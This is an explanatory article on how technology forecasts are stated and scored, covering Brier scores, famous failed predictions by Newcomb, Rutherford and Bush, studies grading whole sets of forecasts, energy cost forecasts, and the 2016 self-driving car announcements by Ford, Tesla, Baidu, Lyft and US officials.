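# Expert scepticism and public ambition in technology forecasting: which predictions about AI and self-driving cars proved wrong

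## How technology forecasts are stated and scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by some date. Companies, founders and politicians make forecasts when they announce products and programmes. Engineers and scientists make them when someone asks whether an announcement is credible. Checking a forecast requires waiting for the date and working out what the forecast was about, and the second is often harder.

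In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in a commercial ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. Two months earlier, in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who had helped found a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would arrive in 2075. The two forecasts describe different capabilities, though a reader could easily take the dates, 54 years apart, for opposing answers to the same question.

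Ford's forecast for 2021 and Shladover's for 2075 are mostly about different cars. Ford specified on its website that its vehicle would run "within geo-fenced areas", that is, inside a boundary drawn on a map. Shladover's date was for a car with no boundary at all, and in the same article he expected cars with tight limits within ten years. They did disagree about which roads would come first, though comparing the two dates does not show this. Shladover had in mind parking garages, slow shuttles on campuses and carefully mapped stretches of freeway, while Ford was planning something like a taxi service.

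### Levels, capability and deployment

Both used the scale set out in SAE International's *J3016* (2021) and its earlier editions, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 2, the highest level a customer could buy in 2016, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within stated limits of place, weather or road type. It also brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, so no human driver needs to stand by. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can go anywhere in its part of the world that a person of ordinary skill could drive. It can stop for a flooded road or a white-out snowstorm and still qualify as Level 5, since a person would have to stop there too.

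A Level 4 forecast means very little unless the forecaster specifies the conditions in which the vehicles will operate. SAE International points out that airport people movers on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 vehicles for decades, so "Level 4 by 2021" was true long before 2016 if the forecast allows any setting. A level describes what the manufacturer designed the finished system to do, and no test establishes it. A prototype with an engineer at the wheel, ready to take over, is still a Level 4 car if the designers intend the final version to drive without human help. A company can therefore own Level 4 cars for years without carrying a passenger in one that has no driver. Ford was already testing cars in three American states in 2016 and expected to have about 30 of them by the end of that year.

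Technology forecasts need to distinguish capability from deployment. Capability is what a system can do in a test, a demonstration or a first success, while deployment is regular use by customers or the public at a stated scale. Years can pass between the two, so a forecaster may be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

The forecast "self-driving cars by 2021" has several possible meanings. It could mean that a prototype completes one trip on a public road with nobody at the wheel, that anyone in one district of one city can hail such a car on an ordinary day, that these cars provide a tenth of all taxi rides, or that a private buyer can own one that goes everywhere. SAE International advises against the word "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose occupant is not driving, and even systems that do only part of the driving. Until someone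 chooses one meaning, an enthusiast and a doubter can both claim in 2021 to have been right.

### Forecasts and targets

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with a date or a probability. A target is a date or result that someone announces as a goal, whether or not they think it likely. A manager who privately gives a project a 30% chance of finishing on time may still announce the planned date, because suppliers and staff need a date to work towards. Outsiders would learn little about the manager's judgement if the project missed that date.

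Ford's announcement falls between a target and a forecast. The company wrote of its "intent", as one would for a target. But the legal notice at the foot of the release says such statements rest on Ford's current expectations, and lists weak demand, defects, new regulation and cybersecurity among the things that could upset them. The website stated flatly that Ford "will have" the vehicle in operation by 2021. None of these versions gives a probability, so an outsider can record whether Ford met the date and how late it was, but cannot tell how likely its managers thought they were to meet it.

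### Who makes the forecasts

A specialist, whom researchers also call a "domain expert", is a person with professional knowledge of the technology or field. Specialists may work in universities, as Shladover did, or in companies, where they see unpublished results but also depend on the project's survival. Executives speak for the whole company to audiences that include investors and recruits. The categories overlap. Raj Nair, for example, who vouched for Ford's plan in the 2016 release, was both its chief technical officer and an executive vice president.

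Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and they are usually not specialists in what they forecast. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They built that record largely on geopolitical questions, so their skill at forecasting technology needs to be tested separately. AI systems have recently begun competing with human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished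 ahead of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

Many forecasts start from trend extrapolation, which assumes the recent rate of change will continue. The results can be too high or too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and found them too low.

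The largest ongoing attempt to compare these groups is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a launch panel of 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, and people from the AI industry and AI policy. They answer a new survey every month for at least three years, with superforecasters and members of the public as comparison groups. Because the same people return, the organisers can see who changes their mind. In spring 2026 they repeated a question from the first survey, and 264 experts and superforecasters had answered it both times (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

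LEAP's questions come with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The organisers asked what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide by 2030, rather than when self-driving cars would arrive. The median expert answered 20%. Because the question specifies a place, a date and a scale, two people who disagree about it cannot both be right.

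Such questions are hard to write well. Murphy and colleagues dropped one, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many respondents had misread it. For another question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would vote in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The first version of the paper gave the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of that scenario. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute changed the wording.

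### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored arithmetically once the question has clear rules and the forecaster has given a number. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten should happen. If twenty-five happen, the forecaster was too doubtful, and if none do, too hopeful.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

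Suppose that three invented people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, gave probabilities for four events, and that by the deadline only the first had happened.

| Event by the deadline | Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis open to the public in one city | 1 | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| The same in twenty cities | 0 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| A Level 4 car on sale to private buyers | 0 | 70% | 0% | 20% |
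| A Level 5 car on sale | 0 | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.325** | **0.205** | **0.045** |

Cleo's four squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.045. Ada's are 0.01, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.325, a worse score than a coin's. Ada correctly predicted the first taxis but expected everything else to follow at once. Ben was on the right side of 50% for three of the four questions but scores only a little better than a coin, because his squared gap on the one event he dismissed is 0.81.

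A fourth person who knew only that about one in four such events happens, and so answered 25% every time, would score 0.1875 and beat Ben. That person would be perfectly calibrated on this set without knowing which event would happen, so good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where lower is better. The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating confidence or doubt makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule, and LEAP ties part of its panelists' pay to one.

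In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began reporting scores on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasters, as a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100%. Coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The change does not alter the rankings, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains.

### Failed dates and safe dates

How strongly a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on the probability she gave it. If Cleo gave an event a 70% chance and it did not happen, her forecast may still have been sound, since events that deserve 70% fail three times in ten. A rival who said 40% gave the failure a 60% chance, compared with Cleo's 30%, so the failure favours the rival by two to one, which is weak evidence. The same failure favours Cleo by thirty to one over someone who said 99%. A single event is strong evidence against a forecaster only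 if she was nearly certain. A date given without a probability might have meant 99% or 55%, so whoever scores it afterwards has to guess.

The wording of a date also affects how likely a forecast is to be right. Shladover recalled in Scientific American that he used to tell people Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, and that people eventually began to quote him as saying it would arrive in 2040. The second claim is far riskier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2040, 5% to arrival during that year, and 85% to arrival later or never. Given those beliefs, "not until after 2040" has an 85% chance of being right, while "in 2040" has a 5% chance.

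A forecast that a technology will arrive "no earlier than" a given year is easy to get right because it covers every later year and the possibility that the technology never arrives. Someone who says of each new technology that it will not be ready in three years will often be right, but many of those forecasts are ones no serious person would have disputed. They deserve credit only where other informed people expected the opposite. On some questions, LEAP avoids this problem by having experts give dates for several probabilities. The median expert gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists.

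### Two errors, and forecasts not yet due

Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate how fast a technology will advance, and different groups can make opposite errors about the same events. Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had expected too little. AI specialists had also expected too little, but by a smaller margin, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. What the leaders promised in six months took between six and 18.

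A count of wrong forecasts can mislead when some forecasts are not yet due. Suppose that in 2016 ten people each predicted the year in which the same invention would appear. Five chose years between 2018 and 2022, and five chose years between 2035 and 2075. If the invention has not appeared by the end of 2026, the five early forecasts are wrong. The late ones cannot be proved wrong until the invention appears or their dates pass, so the doubters seem to have made no errors. If the invention then appears in 2027, all five late forecasts will be wrong too, and each group will have five errors.

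Scoring forecasts before they all fall due can also make forecasters look too cautious. If someone predicted in 2022 that twenty AI results would arrive in 2032, the only errors visible by 2026 are results that arrived early. Predictions of results that will arrive late or never can't be scored as wrong yet. The remedy is to fix the list of questions in advance, select those that fall due by a given date, and score all of them, including the ones where nothing happened.

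The AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what the Ledger considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, one of the five settled forecasts had come true, a success rate of 20%. Six more were still open, so the final rate could be anything from 9% to 64%.

Carefully run tournaments face the same difficulty. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity over short and long horizons in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions about 2030 remain open, and the institute acknowledges in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that until they close, nobody knows how closely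 accuracy over three years correlates with accuracy over eight.

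## What earlier technology forecasts got right and wrong

It is too early to judge forecasts about 2030, but many older forecasts are long past their dates. In the most famous ones, an eminent scientist called something impossible and somebody then did it. People usually repeat these forecasts without the reasoning behind them, which makes it hard to tell a foolish forecast from a sensible one that failed.

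### Three famous refusals

Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer and mathematician, published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in a weekly magazine on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later. The sentence people usually quote comes from the essay's reprint in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). Newcomb considered it as fully demonstrated as any physical fact that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine "by which men shall fly long distances through the air". By 1906 the Wrights had flown 24 miles in one flight, though few people knew of it or believed it.

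Newcomb doubted that a flying machine could carry a person, mainly because of a scaling law. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much. He thought a machine the size of a watch might carry a button across a room, but one large enough for a person would probably never leave the ground.

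The law is correct for two machines of the same design at the same speed. But lift also rises with speed, and Newcomb had explained earlier in the essay that a wing moving fast enough can bear any weight. He also granted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a designer could escape the law by changing the design instead of enlarging it. His remaining objections were practical, chiefly that engines were heavy and that a machine held up by its speed would drop when it slowed to land. Those were real problems in 1903, and the Wrights were solving them with a light petrol engine and years of glider practice. Newcomb had considered only steam and electricity. He was not a specialist in flight, so his mistake is weak evidence of how well specialists forecast.

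On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of drawing power from the atom were "moonshine". Reports differ on how sweeping his claim was. In the Ashburton Guardian's cable report, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he said experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The journal Nature, as quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), reported that he warned people who looked for "sources of power in atomic transmutations".

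Backreaction defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and such a machine still consumes far more energy than the few nuclei it hits will release. He also did not underestimate the energy inside the atom, which Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* credits him with understanding better than anyone. He had no way of knowing about a reaction that keeps itself going. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, and physicists soon showed that each split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei without any beam. A team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

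Rutherford had expressed similar doubts in a 1923 interview, reported under the title *The Power of the Atom*. He gave no date, so it is unclear whether he meant "not in the next fifteen years", which proved correct, or "never", which proved badly wrong.

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee on 3 December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years" (Gainor, 2011, *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*). Germany's V-2 rocket had carried a ton of explosive about 200 miles, and Bush thought this was close to the limit for a single-stage rocket burning chemical fuel. A longer range would require a smaller load, a bigger rocket or several stages, and he expected the cost to be enormous. He also expected the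 missiles to be inaccurate, and atomic bombs were too scarce and expensive to risk on them. In a 1949 book he concluded that such missiles would "never stand the test of cost analysis".

The first American and Soviet intercontinental missiles both flew in 1957, less than twelve years after the testimony and eight years after the book. Twelve years is arguably "many", but Bush was more clearly wrong about cost, since by the late 1960s these missiles were both countries' main means of delivering nuclear weapons. Even so, Gainor considers the limited power of early atomic bombs and the technical difficulties the main reasons the United States gave the missiles low priority before 1954. Hydrogen bombs then strengthened the case for the missiles, because they packed far more destructive power into a small load.

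The chemist Harold Urey and the physicists Philip Morrison and Leo Szilard disagreed with Bush, speaking favourably of atomic missiles at the same hearings. Bush also had some power over the outcome. As head of the board that coordinated military research, he advised the defence secretary in 1948 that long-range missiles would be a waste.

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, sorted mistakes like these into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A failure of nerve happens when forecasters have all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. A failure of imagination happens when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and forecasters do not allow for it. Clarke counted Newcomb's and Bush's forecasts as failures of nerve and Rutherford's as a failure of imagination.

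The distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is useful but easier to apply afterwards than at the time. Newcomb's forecast fits the first category well. He allowed that some great discovery might make flight possible, but underrated what engineers could do with what they already had. Bush is harder to classify because he was reasoning about a weapon whose value depended on a bomb that nobody had yet built. Forecasters can guard against a failure of nerve by rechecking their argument, but to guard against a failure of imagination they have to leave some probability for discoveries that nobody can describe, and no calculation gives the right amount.

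### Promises that failed, and the trouble with anecdotes

Confident promises have failed just as badly. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children could expect electricity at home "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but customers still pay according to how much they use. A year after Strauss's speech, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that researchers would find a way to control fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory for the first time got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn far more energy from the grid than the reaction released.

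Whether the often-mocked forecast of flying cars failed depends on whether it was about capability or deployment. The engineer Carie Mullins uses flying cars as an example in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because inventors had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list ones that failed. Adding to either list would be easy but would settle nothing, because an error rate requires a count of all the forecasts, including the dull ones. A book might collect ten dismissals by specialists that turned out to be wrong. Those same ten examples would mean an error rate of 1% if specialists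 made a thousand dismissals in that period, or 50% if they made twenty.

People also forget sceptical forecasts that prove correct, because no later event reminds them. Newcomb's essay contains several forecasts besides the famous one. He dismissed a scheme for a balloon that would float because it had a vacuum inside, and no known material has yet made one practical. He thought a very large airship might outrun the fastest Atlantic liners, and by the late 1920s German airships were doing so. He doubted that airships could compete with steamships for freight, and they never did. Newcomb's record across the whole essay is mixed, with one very confident mistake.

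Newcomb also pointed out that forecasters can fail to foresee an invention at all, an error that no list of predictions can reveal. He wrote that a wise person asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would have listed flying machines but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. According to Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future*, Clarke made the same observation about X-rays, which nobody had predicted. Clarke's list of inventions that people did expect includes submarines and robots, but also invisibility and communication with the dead.

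### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. It is the best-known list of forecasts that researchers have scored in full. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges from industry and universities rated each item on a five-point scale, which ran from roughly "what were they thinking?" to a remarkable prediction that had materialised. An item counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction".

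The judges passed about 45 of the hundred forecasts. They gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and digging, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, but this remark is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred their confidence from a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. The book described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which puts their probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have thought each of the hundred innovations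 on the main list more than 83% likely. If they had given every item 90% and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50% (lower is better).

Three other studies scored larger or more varied collections. For *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) worked from 300 forecasts that their company had assembled for the US Department of Defense. The same company later produced Mullins's study for Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel by a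 US Army intelligence officer.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "good prediction" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts over short and long horizons | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, ten years or more ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 37% |
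| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | Working system anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the spread comes from the different criteria for success in the third column. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, so a forecast failed if the event happened in 1995. Kott and Perconti did not penalise early arrival. They measured capability, accepting a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Most of the forecasts could therefore count as correct even for an army that had bought none of the systems.

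The measured accuracy of even one set of forecasts depends on the measure used. The 76% is an average that includes partial credit. The figure is 81% if every forecast that was at least half right is counted, and 89% if the count includes those that pointed to a line of research still active and promising. Kott and Perconti also rewrote cautious statements as definite ones, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". The ten judges were senior scientists employed by the US Army, who made their assessments by 2018, two years before the forecasts were due.

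### Which fields, which horizons, which direction

The studies agree most about which fields had the more accurate forecasts. Albright found that about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for forecasts about military technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with mainly physical effects. Accuracy was 95% for sensors and 50% for weapons fired at visible targets. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data.

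Albright suggested, in a passage Kott and Perconti quote, that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967, so a forecaster needed only to assume that the trend would continue. This explanation seems plausible, though none of the studies tested it. Driverless cars are partly a computing technology, since they depend on software and sensors, but they are also heavy machines that have to work safely in traffic.

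Forecasters can have a high success rate in computing and still misjudge the speed of change. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) judged that members of the same group had expected far more change in materials, transport, medicine and ways of living than actually came. Electronics was the one large area where someone projecting past trends in 1966 would have expected too little change. Kay also mentions automated grocery shops, which engineers could have built but customers did not want.

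The studies disagree on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline across the 435 forecasts of all kinds that could be checked, with 34% correct at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The two collections covered different documents and subjects, which may explain the difference. The 30% rule also makes it easier for long forecasts to count as correct, because it gives a 30-year forecast a window of 18 years and a ten-year forecast only six. The success rate could therefore stay level even if longer forecasts missed by more years.

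The direction of error is even harder to establish. Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins concluded that events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. But this comparison only works for events that have happened, so it excludes the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of things that never arrived.

Only 16% of the 61 forecasts by expert panels in Mullins succeeded, the lowest rate of any method with a sizeable sample. Only 19 had come true at a date that could be included in the comparison, and those events happened on average about six years earlier than the panels had expected. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the panels predicted many events that did not happen and gave dates that were too late for many that did.

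Those panels support only limited conclusions. All but one of the 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some were so vague that the event seemed to have happened before the forecast was made. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Interpreting other forecasts this loosely could make those events look early too.

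Lists of expected inventions, such as Kahn and Wiener's, contain only predictions that something will arrive, so checking them can reveal only where forecasters expected too much. Kott and Perconti's list was nearly as one-sided, although one of their sources had also predicted that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available. They call their failure to count unforeseen technologies a profound limitation, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it did not expect as from one that never came. A small study they cite included both kinds of prediction. In 1981, its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right.

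### Specialists against trends

Mullins also found that forecasts made by extending numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, three times the rate of the expert panels, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

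That is some evidence against relying on specialists, but the comparison is not fair, because the trend forecasts and the expert forecasts were about different things. Forecasters can extend a trend only where someone has collected data, which is much easier for population or the efficiency of an existing machine than for something not yet invented. Trend extrapolation can also go badly wrong. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the records of well-known futurists, scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% and partly blamed the assumption that exponential progress must continue.

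Mullins did not show that every forecasting method beats guessing, though the study lists this among its findings. Random guesses had an estimated success rate of 21%, and the test could only have shown that a method did worse than that. After some extreme cases were removed, the expert panels' success rate was 17%, a shortfall that chance could explain. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find its random-guess baseline convincing.

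More broadly, he concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from the historical record. Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. They often use words such as "reliable" or "wide access" that could apply to several decades. Even exact forecasts can be hard to check, because governments stop publishing a statistic or redefine an age group. Forecasters also usually had little reason to try hard, since nobody involved in the most prominent exercises seems to have gone back to check the results. It is also impossible to tell a difficult forecast from an easy one without knowing what an informed person of the time would have said.

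### Energy costs

Forecasts of energy costs avoid several of these problems because the costs are measured every year and specialists have given ranges as well as single best guesses. They are also the best-measured case of specialists expecting too little progress.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of forecast with the costs observed in 2019. One came from expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists estimate the range of possible future costs and how likely each value is. The other came from simple statistical models that project future costs from past ones. They covered six energy technologies for which both survey answers and real costs were available.

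The models are based on two patterns in how costs fall. Under Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip-maker Intel, cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, three doublings reduce it to about 51% of the original (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Production of a young technology can double several times in a decade, so costs can fall very fast without any single breakthrough. A specialist who thinks about one engineering improvement at a time may easily miss this.

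The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the specialists' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer to it. Specialists who gave too narrow a range were overconfident as well as wrong. But the models also underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because government policies and markets had shifted the whole energy sector in a new direction, a change that no one could have predicted from past costs. In other parts of the sector, such as hydrogen and carbon capture, forecasters have tended to expect too much.

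In 2015, researchers asked 163 wind power specialists to estimate future costs. The median expectation was a fall of 24 to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm, and of 35 to 41% by 2050. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in 2020 and found that costs had fallen much faster since 2015 than the first survey had predicted.

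By 2020 the specialists expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what the 2015 survey had forecast, partly because costs had already fallen and partly because they expected further improvement. However, five years is a short test of a forecast for 2050. After 2021 developers of offshore wind farms faced higher interest rates and material prices, and in 2023 the Danish company Ørsted abandoned two large projects off New Jersey, so the 2020 forecasts may yet prove too low.

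## The 2016 announcements of self-driving cars and what followed

Forecasts about self-driving cars from around 2016 are harder to check than forecasts of wind power costs, because the companies and officials who made them usually gave a date without defining success. The best-known ones are also a biased sample, since people quote them mainly because they failed or seemed to.

### The announcements

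Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune (2015) in December 2015 that the company would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years", and he specified Level 4. He meant that the technology would be ready by then. He thought regulators would need about another year to approve it, and five or more years in some places.

In June 2016 Wang Jing, head of the driverless car project at the Chinese search company Baidu, said Baidu would mass-produce autonomous vehicles in five years, as Korosec (2016) reported in *Baidu Wants to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the Masses by 2021*. Baidu had earlier announced plans to introduce such vehicles in ten Chinese cities within three years and to have a shuttle on public roads by the end of 2018. Korosec also reported that Chris Urmson, then the director of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, wanted to commercialise the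 technology by 2020.

On 1 July 2016 BMW, the chip-maker Intel and the camera company Mobileye announced that they would bring "highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021" (BMW Group, 2016). Their plan covered Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person has to take over when the car signals. The partners could therefore claim success with a car that still needed a driver, although they also wrote about fleets of cars with no human inside by 2021.

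Ford was more specific. It announced on 16 August 2016 that its Level 4 car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would be "available in high volumes", but did not say how many cars that meant. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) includes the full press release. Durbin's *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016) explains that Ford decided to remove the driver because its engineers had not found a way to keep drivers alert enough to take over from a car that mostly drove itself. Private buyers would have to wait. Electrek considered the 2021 date normal for the car industry and later than those of Google and Tesla.

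John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, published an essay on 18 September 2016, reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*. He wrote that autonomous fleets would "account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years", and that by 2025 private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities. In a later slide presentation, Lyft repeated both forecasts and also predicted one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025. These claims are bolder than Ford's and easier to check, since "majority" and "one billion" are quantities.

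On 19 October 2016, Tesla announced that all the cars it was building had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", in a blog post that CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reproduced. *Hands at 10 and 2* (Brown, 2021) reports that Musk described it on a conference call that day as the hardware for Level 5. Ten months earlier he had promised only Level 4. He warned that validating the software and getting regulators' approval would take "some time". He also announced a goal, quoted by Carsales, that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, drop off its passenger and go to park, without anyone needing to touch it on the way, even to charge it. This was a target rather than a forecast, though few people who quote it make that distinction.

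The most prominent official to give a date was Anthony Foxx, the US transport secretary. In August 2016 he told BuzzFeed News that when people asked him, as they often did, when they would be able to get into an autonomous car, he answered that "it could be five years, it could be less" (*Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says*). Being able to get into one is a much weaker claim than the headline's "mainstream". Foxx went further in a November interview quoted in *“The Jetsons” comes to life* (Rozsa, 2016). By 2021, he said, "we will see autonomous vehicles in operation across the country", and families would call one to take them to work or school. He expected his daughter, who would turn 16 that year, to use such a service instead of getting a driving licence. *Where’s My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) quoted a version in which he said fully autonomous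 cars would be "everywhere" by 2021, which is stronger than either of his statements.

The press figure of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 came from Business Insider, whose analysts counted any car able to "accelerate, brake, and steer a car’s course with limited or no driver interaction", according to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*. That includes cars whose drivers have to watch the road constantly. The analysts expected the first fully autonomous cars in 2019, with a person still behind the wheel for legal reasons, and did not expect large numbers of driverless cars until well after 2020. The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the figure without the definition. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) presented it as a forecast for American roads alone.

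The forecast was too low by Business Insider's own definition. Canalys counted 11.2 million cars sold with Level 2 features in 2020, up 78% from 2019 (*Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020*, 2021). That implies sales of about 6.3 million in 2019 and more than 17 million over the two years. But Hagerty found no car on the market in early 2020 that could drive itself without human help, so anyone who took "self-driving" literally had been badly misled.

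Some rarely quoted forecasts from the same period were fairly accurate. According to Gizmodo Australia, the consultancy McKinsey predicted in 2017 that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first inside mapped boundaries, and that validating them might take years. In 2017, Honda expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. It introduced one in March 2021, though it leased out only about a hundred.

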